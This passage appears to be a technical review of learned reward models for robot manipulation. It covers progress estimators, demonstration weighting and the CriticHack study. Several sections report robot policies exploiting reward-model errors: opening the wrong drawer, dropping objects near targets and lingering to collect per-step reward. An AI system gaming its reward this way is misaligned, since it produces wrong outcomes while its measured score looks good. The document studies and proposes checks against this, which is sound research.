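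That failure is visible in the final image, but others are harder to catch. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that altered recordings of successes cannot represent the failures that robots produce. They compared three reward models, including ReWiND, with human judgements of real attempts. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time for pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% of the time for tool use. Guessing would score 50%. In a separate example, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl the robot had been told to avoid, and all three models still predicted high rewards. The comparison did not include SARM, but SARM's reversed clips don't show such collisions either.

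### Weighting recordings instead of searching for reward

Chen and colleagues had 200 hours of folding demonstrations of mixed quality. Ordinary imitation gives every recorded movement the same weight. Their method compares SARM's progress score before and after each block of 25 actions, which lasts a little under a second, and sets the weight from the change:

- If progress falls, the weight is 0.
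- If it rises by more than 0.01, fast enough to finish the task in about 83 seconds, the weight is 1.
- In between, the weight rises from 0 towards 1 according to how the change compares with the average.

They also trained one policy on the 20 hours of demonstrations that each took under two minutes, and another with weights from ReWiND. They ran 12 trials of each policy on each task.

| Training data | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
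|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Demonstrations under two minutes | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| All demonstrations, ReWiND weights | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| All demonstrations, SARM weights | 10/12 | 8/12 |

The advantage over equal weights is clear. The lead over ReWiND is less certain with so few trials.

Even ReWiND's weights helped, although the model had misjudged a quarter of the test attempts. One reason is that weighting limits the effect of an error. If 1% of the recorded movements are bad but get full weight, and the rest have an average weight of 0.5, the bad movements make up about 2% of what the policy copies. That share doesn't grow during training, because the policy can't add recordings.

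Reinforcement learning removes this limit. Tian and colleagues formulate it as a search for the policy with the highest expected score from the reward model, so in every attempt a policy can return to a situation that the model overrates.

Weighting can still do harm when the model's errors are systematic. If the model overrates a common bad habit, the policy will copy it. The model can also underrate movements the robot may need to learn. When a person pulls a bad fold apart to redo it, for example, progress falls and those movements get no weight.

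Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes an independent use of SARM to rank and weight demonstrations of T-shirt folding. The team treated the whole task as one stage and labelled progress by elapsed time, which saved annotation work but brought back the problem that SARM's stages were meant to solve. Their robot eventually folded shirts with 90% success, but they had also selected better recordings and collected new ones, so SARM's contribution to that result is unclear.

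### SARM2: shared action types and practice on the robot

SARM needs new stage labels for every task. *SARM2* replaces them with 21 types of action that recur across tasks, such as picking, placing, folding and inserting. A 22nd "null" class covers rare actions and is the fallback when the model is uncertain. The researchers drew the training data from 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks, taking three hours for each class so that common actions would not dominate.

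The same action type can occur many times in a task, so it doesn't mark progress as a stage does. When a robot clears a table, for example, "place" doesn't show how many plates are left. A second network therefore estimates how much of the task remains, using camera images, joint readings, a description of the task and the predicted action type. The action type determines how the network chooses two of its ten specialised parts to make the estimate. A wrong action type can make the estimate less accurate, but it doesn't move the score into another stage's range, which a wrong stage prediction would do in SARM.

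The estimator identifies the action correctly 85% of the time on average. Its accuracy is 98% for folding T-shirts but only 58% for putting away an umbrella. Without it, the error in the progress estimates on ten tasks rises from 0.020 to 0.034.

SARM2's developers then used the model to improve policies through practice:

1. A policy learns to copy demonstrations.
2. It makes 50 to 100 attempts on the real robot, and people label each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. This takes two to three hours and happens only once per task.
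3. The reward model trains further on these labels. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning on the original demonstrations improves the policy.
4. The policy makes about 100 new attempts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates the policy. This step repeats, with a person resetting the scene.

The updates train a small network that adjusts the original policy's movements, with a penalty for large adjustments. They also use a reward for the final outcome of each attempt. The table shows results after three rounds.

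| Training | Fold flat shorts | Fold crumpled shorts | Clean whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Copying, with SARM2 weights | 6/12 | 5/12 | 10/20 |
| Reinforcement learning on demonstrations | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Practice, rewarded for success only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Practice, rewarded by Robometer | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Practice, rewarded by SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

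All three practice runs started from the policy in the third row. Robometer, a more general reward model, had also trained on the labelled attempts. On recorded data, reinforcement learning did about as well as weighting, so most of the later gain came from practice.

In the whiteboard task, one arm is supposed to hold the board by its top corner while the other wipes. The first policy sometimes gripped the lower bar of the stand instead, which made the board tilt and spring back with every stroke. This grip was slow and might topple the board, but measured progress could still rise because the board got cleaner. The researchers labelled these segments as adjustments worth zero reward, and the policy stopped using the grip.

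This worked because the bad grip appeared in the attempts that people labelled. Those attempts came from the weakest policy, which makes the widest range of mistakes, but a false positive that only a better policy can reach would go unlabelled. The penalty on large adjustments and the short training give a policy little chance to find such a false positive. Success kept rising over the three rounds, but a longer run would be a harder test. The action types also don't specify the object, so picking up the wrong object still counts as "pick".

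When the robot was trying to flatten crumpled shorts, the reward stayed flat or became noisy because the model could not reliably detect whether each attempt had helped. This reward gives the policy little guidance in the hardest part of the task.

### RoboLongR: remembering whether the drawer is empty

To store an object in a drawer, a robot has to open the drawer, put the object in and close it. If it skips the middle stage, the final image can look like a success. Apart from the opening frame, SARM's input covers only about the last eight seconds, which may not include the moment when the object should have gone in.

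*RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that uses the whole attempt so far. The model processes up to 100 frames at a time and carries forward a learned summary of earlier frames.

Memory helps only if the model learns to use it, and successful demonstrations include no examples of skipped stages. RoboLongR therefore cuts each demonstration into segments and swaps two of them in some copies. For example, the drawer video might show opening, closing and then placing. The target score is 0 from the first out-of-place segment onward.

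The swapped video is an imperfect copy of the real failure because its closing segment comes from a successful demonstration, so the object is already in the drawer instead of still outside it. The program also cuts at sharp changes in predicted progress, which may not match the real stages. Even so, the model scored a real failed drawer attempt well below a valid one.

In a larger test on 180 demonstrations, RoboLongR ranked the correct version above a reordered one 90% of the time, compared with 55% for ReWiND. Reordering creates visible jumps, which a model could learn to detect instead of the order. To test for this, the researchers replaced a segment with the same stage from another demonstration, which also creates jumps but keeps the stages in order. This lowered the average score by 0.05, compared with 0.40 for reordering, so jumps alone probably don't explain the result.

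The reward model learned from 88 simulated tasks and 4,000 recordings of real robots. The researchers then used it to train policies on 18 other simulated tasks. Before this training, each policy learned to imitate 20 demonstrations of its task.

| Reward during practice | Success on nine tasks with strong ordering | Success on nine tasks with flexible ordering |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 8.2% | 7.4% |
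| Success only | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| ReWiND | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| RoboLongR | 37.8% | 25.9% |

The gain over ReWiND is larger on tasks where order matters, as expected from the method's design, but these tasks also require different movements from the others. Removing the reordered videos lowered average success over all 18 tasks from 31.8% to 24.3%, and removing the memory instead lowered it to 28.9%. On a real arm, RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10. On the drawer task, RoboLongR succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and ReWiND in 2.

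Training on reordered videos can also penalize good behavior. A robot setting a table can put the plate down before or after the glass, but one of those orders is labeled wrong when it appears in a reordered video.

### Correcting failures that keep scoring high

RoboLongR also trains its reward model on the policy's failures. The program flags a failed attempt if its score exceeded 0.65 at any point. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, the reward model takes one training step that lowers its scores for all three. Any other attempt resets the count.

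This can catch false positives that nobody anticipated, including ones that depend on the details of a grasp, if the simulator, a person or a reliable success check supplies the final outcome. It works best once a policy repeats the same mistake. The waiting times below assume that each attempt has the same independent chance of being a high-scoring failure.

| Share of attempts that fail with a high score | Average attempts before a correction |
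|---|---|
| 90% | 4 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 10% | 1,110 |

Training on the real arm lasted 120 attempts per task, so an occasional false positive would probably never trigger a correction. A correction lowers the score of every moment in the three attempts, including stages the robot completed properly. In simulation, corrections raised average success by about three percentage points, from 28.4%.

A policy can also collect reward while its score stays below the threshold. RoboLongR gives its progress score as a reward at every step and ends the episode at success, with no bonus for finishing. With a discount of 1% per step, staying at a score of 0.6 for another 100 steps earns about 38, while finishing immediately earns at most 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favor long, unfinished attempts.

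### RARM: no reward without a confident match

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds reward when its progress estimate is uncertain. It needs only one successful demonstration of a task and no stage labels. It compares the robot's last few frames with every short clip in the demonstration and uses the position of the best match as the progress estimate. If that match falls below a threshold, the estimate stays where it was, whereas STDR sends unfamiliar frames back to stage 0. The threshold for each clip depends on how strongly the demonstration matches itself at that point.

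The robot gets a reward of 1 only when a confident match takes progress to a new maximum. A robot that holds a pose rated too highly is therefore rewarded once, rather than at every step as in RoboLongR. In one pair of clothes-folding attempts, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one. Without the confidence test, it received 1.89 times as much as the successful one.

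The table shows successes in 30 trials on a real robot, after 90 practice attempts per task.

| Task | Before practice | Success-only reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over a container | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the handover, Robometer's detailed reward was worse than a reward for success alone, whereas ReWiND's flawed scores had still been useful as weights for recorded demonstrations. The tasks and models differ, but these results fit the argument that reward accuracy matters more when a policy learns by practising than when it learns from recorded demonstrations.

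RARM's confidence test rejects states that look unlike the demonstration, such as a badly crumpled shirt, but not failures that look right. A robot closing an empty drawer may closely match the end of the demonstration, and RARM allows progress to jump ahead. The robot loses some reward by skipping a stage. If opening, placing and closing each offer 20 rewards, skipping placing leaves at most about 40 of the 60. But once progress has reached the end, the robot gets no reward for going back to put the object in.

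*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares movements instead of positions. Its model uses the preceding video to predict how the scene should change next, then scores how closely the actual change matches the prediction. In principle, this could penalise the robot if a drawer closes when an object should be going into it.

RARM has difficulty with repeated actions because the same view can occur at several points in a demonstration. Like other camera-based rewards, it can also miss a loose grip, because it may match a loose grip to the demonstration with as much confidence as a firm one.

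## CriticHack: what policies do when a learned success model is the reward

RARM needs a demonstration of each task it scores. A general-purpose reward model needs only a video and a written instruction, so the same model can score tasks involving a drawer, a bowl or an ear of corn. Relying on an instruction adds a source of error, because the score should depend on which object the instruction names. In a wrong-object failure, the policy performs the requested action on a different object, such as opening the top drawer when told to open the middle one. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained policies on two general-purpose reward models and found that wrong-object failures rose along with success.

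### RoboReward and Robometer

The models in *RoboReward* watch a whole attempt and score it from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Most of the available recordings showed successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Adding these artificial failures reduced the average error of the smaller of the two models from 1.45 points to 0.85.

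The larger model then supplied the reward for practice on a real arm. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person judged the attempts instead, success reached 75% and 90% for the two tasks. In simulation, reward models with smaller scoring errors produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers concluded that a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts is a good guide to how useful it will be in training.

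Robometer learned from over a million videos, including many real failures. For each frame, it estimates progress and the probability that the task is done. It also predicts which of two videos shows the better attempt.

*Robometer* compares its reward model with the smaller RoboReward model on a real arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. Each model supplied the reward and decided when an attempt had succeeded. During training, RoboReward produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives, often because the robot had handled the wrong object. Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

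Zero errors in 18 is a good result, but up to about 15% of Robometer's positives could still be false. Most of RoboReward's positives were false, yet the policy's success rate still nearly tripled, so a large improvement in the policy does not mean that the reward model's positives are reliable.

A second experiment had two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on. The reward at each step was a fixed base plus the model's progress estimate, which lies between 0 and 1.

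| Situation | Base | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one | −2 | −2 to −1 |
| Stage two, not finished | −1 | −1 to 0 |
| Stage two, judged complete | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The base keeps the stages in order, much as the stage number does in DrS. However, the reward model replaces the simulator's stage indicator in determining when stage one is over. For the same progress estimate, a false positive adds 1 to the reward at every later step. It also switches the policy's instruction to "put the lid on" while the pot is empty.

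RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot dropped the corn near the pot. The policy trained with this reward kept dropping corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%. With Robometer as the reward, the success rate rose from 20% to 70%.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues used a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The instruction was "open the middle drawer", and an attempt succeeded if that drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. Luo and colleagues judged these outcomes from the simulator's exact state, while the reward models received only the instruction and eight camera frames.

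All the runs in the table started from the same policy, which had been trained on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each run then trained this policy for 5,040 attempts. In the main experiment, the reward was Robometer's success probability for the last frame. In a control, the reward was how far the middle drawer was open, as measured by the simulator and capped at the required 54 millimetres. The table gives changes in percentage points, based on 512 test attempts per policy.

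| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's completion measure | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The averages are uncertain by three to five points, but the results from the two groups of runs don't overlap. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9.2 points in every run of the main Robometer experiment and by at most 4.1 points in every completion run. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the gap.

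The success rate also doesn't reflect some of the damage, because a robot that opens both drawers counts as successful. Luo and colleagues later added three runs for each of these two rewards. Across all eight runs, the share of attempts that opened only the middle drawer rose by 4.8 points with Robometer and 10.8 with the completion measure. In about half of Robometer's additional successes, the robot had also pulled the upper drawer further out.

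Robometer's published recipe subtracts 1 point per step, adds the progress estimate, and stops the attempt once the success probability passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the 0.6 threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It accepted the failures at step 236 of 300 on average, and the successes at step 295. Opening the wrong drawer was therefore a faster way to end the per-step penalty. The bowl experiment had no false positives, but that result did not carry over to the cabinet, where the two drawers look alike and differ mainly in position.

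The researchers also tested policies from three Robometer runs and three completion runs on a real Franka arm without further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion measure | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures is unlikely to be chance, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 25 points. The rise in success from 10.8% to 17.5% could be chance. These trials show that the bad habit carries over to a real robot. All the training took place in simulation, so they don't show what would happen if the robot trained on real camera images.

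### Why the usual checks passed

Before trusting a reward model, a team would normally test whether it separates successes from failures, then check whether the policy's success rate rises during training. The second test catches some exploitation. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated nut-assembly task in which false positives kept raising the predicted reward while the policy never succeeded. In the drawer task, however, real success rose.

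Robometer also did well on the first test. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was .850 for successes against all failures, but .539, hardly better than guessing, against wrong-object failures alone.

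The overall figure is an average, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures (17%), and the other 352 (83%) mostly made little progress. Against those 352, the AUROC was .914:

0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .76.

The average error used to judge RoboReward over thousands of varied recordings has the same weakness, because errors on a rare kind of failure barely affect it. It could not have revealed that the larger RoboReward model gave successes and wrong-object failures on the drawer task the same mean score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

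To find out what Robometer's score depended on, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions.

| Instruction | Mean score when the middle drawer opened | Mean score in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | .68 | .62 |
| "open the top drawer" | .75 | .60 |
| "pick up the cup" | .01 | .02 |

The score drops sharply when the instruction names an unrelated action, but barely changes with the drawer it names. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still score higher than those that opened the top one. Subtracting one instruction's score from the other's therefore doesn't help, and ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

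The training data probably explains much of this. To teach Robometer to use the instruction, its developers paired videos with instructions from other tasks and set the target progress to 0. They drew these pairs from the whole dataset, so the model could often have rejected a mismatch from the scene or the kind of action alone. When two videos show different tasks, the trained model picks the right one 97.6% of the time. Two drawers in one cabinet require a finer distinction. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

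Other models also give high scores when the robot moves the wrong object. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was told to put an onion in a big pot but put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. The two RoboReward models scored this 4 and 5 out of 5, while the paper's own model correctly gave it 1. This single recorded example doesn't show how well the new model would work as a reward. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that vision-language models detect dropped objects far more often than objects taken to the wrong place. It also found that larger versions of a model score much like smaller ones, so a bigger model alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

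### When an outcome becomes more common

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher mean score than wrong-object failures, .64 against .61. Training still did not replace the wrong drawer with the right one, because most of the starting policy's attempts were neither successes nor wrong-object failures, and their scores were much lower.

A simplified model of training makes this precise. Suppose training maximises

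average reward − *β* × (distance from the starting policy),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number *β* sets the price of moving away from the starting policy, so a large *β* means weak optimisation. The best solution multiplies the probability of every possible execution by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

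When *β* is large, exp(*r*/*β*) is close to 1 + *r*/*β*. Take an outcome that makes up a share *p* of the starting policy's executions and has mean reward *m*, and let *M* be the mean reward over all executions. Then

new share ≈ *p* × (1 + *m*/*β*) / (1 + *M*/*β*) ≈ *p* × [1 + (*m* − *M*)/*β*].

The outcome becomes more common if *m* is greater than *M*. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

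For the drawer task, *M* is .32. The table uses *β* = 2 in the formula only as an example. The mean of .18 for other failures follows from the remaining figures.

| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 1.16 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 1.145 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | .18 | 0.93 | 63.9% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increase at nearly the same rate, while other failures decrease. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second drawer study with a different starting policy and layout. They compared attempts from identical starting conditions before and after Robometer training. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

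Longer training might eventually favor success, since it has the higher score. But if each outcome's mean score stayed the same, wrong-object failures would keep growing until successes outnumbered other failures by about 14 to 1. Wrong-object failures would have shrunk from the start only if Robometer's mean score for them had been below about .27, the mean of everything else.

Strong optimisation behaves differently because it favours the highest scores, regardless of the averages. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, training left the network that produced the movements fixed and only chose which of 24 noise sequences to feed into it. In two runs with one of the training algorithms, the policy settled on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107 out of 128 attempts, and successes fell from 22 to 8, a drop that a team tracking the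 success rate would have noticed.

The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts until their mean score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over all eight runs, they actually rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviors occur, whereas training also produces movements that the starting policy never made.

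### Predicting a stacking policy

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace almost any other attempt, so the mean over all attempts is the right comparison. A stacking task showed that this mean isn't always the right comparison. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, lay nearby.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, it usually went to the same place and stacked whichever cube was there. Stacking the decoy therefore means not stacking the target, so training should favor the decoy only if its stacks score higher than the target's.

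Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube the robot used. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it. Two of the decoy scores below are estimates based on the scores they report for each colour and position.

| Arrangement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before and after training |
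|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | .67 | .55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | About .52 | .73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, both decoy colours | About .45 | .67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two arrangements where wrong-object stacks disappeared, success reached 88% and 84%. Swapping the cubes was enough to change whether a policy trained with the same reward model learned the right task or the wrong one.

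The second arrangement also shows how heavily the prediction depends on choosing the right comparison. The mean score over all attempts was .34, below the decoy's .52, so the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted an increase. The researchers predicted correctly because they had noticed how the starting policy chose its cube, but such a habit could be hard to spot on an unfamiliar task.

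### A check before training

The growth rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a team can apply it before spending anything on training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

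The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues used it, and in seven of those they made the prediction before training. On the real robot's videos, Robometer's scores averaged .59 for the starting policy's wrong-object failures and .10 for all of that policy's attempts, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

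The nine-out-of-nine result is encouraging, but the studies are closely related. They cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and all the rewards come from Robometer or RoboReward. The real-robot trials cover only the drawer. It is still unknown how well the check works for cloth, tools or tasks with many stages.

The check also needs outcome labels, which can come from a simulator's exact state or from a person labeling a few hundred videos of a real robot. Either way, someone has to anticipate each failure and give it its own category. If the wrong drawer had been counted among the "other failures", the group's low average would have hidden its high scores. The check also can't flag behavior that the starting policy never shows, such as the peculiar arm movement that fooled the fixed classifier in Singh's pushing example.

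If the check rejects a reward, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures had already increased by the first checkpoint and kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point.

### Putting the other objects back

A wrong-object failure scores well because the camera shows something moving as it would in a success. To remove that motion from the images, Luo and colleagues edited the frames after each simulated attempt. They restored the stored state for each of the eight frames, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score.

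If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new images show its arm in the same place but the drawer back in its starting position. The mean score for wrong-object failures dropped from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while the mean for successes dropped only from .64 to .61. The check therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase.

The results of three training runs on the drawer task agreed. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the simulator's completion measure. On the real arm, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies. They opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original policies. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks fell to zero.

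Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer that far.

This repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit its state. It therefore relies on privileged state, which a camera-based reward is meant to do without. In the drawer task, a designer with that access could measure the drawer directly. The repair is more useful when a task is easy to simulate but its success is hard to define in code.

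It also doesn't fix errors about the named objects. If the instruction names corn and a pot, and the robot drops the corn beside the pot, both objects are left in place and the misleading image doesn't change. For an instruction such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl", the program also has to work out which fruit to leave in place.

For a real robot, a small success classifier trained on the task itself may be more practical. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled drawer attempts, many of them by policies trained on learned rewards. The classifier used features from the policy's cameras and no object positions. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could have supplied them.

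In the second drawer study, the results were as follows, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer alone | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Robometer multiplied by the small classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |
| Small classifier alone | +15.8 | −1.2 |

The classifier corrected Robometer's error, but adding Robometer to the classifier had no measurable benefit. For this one task, a few hundred relevant labels were more useful than a million general videos.
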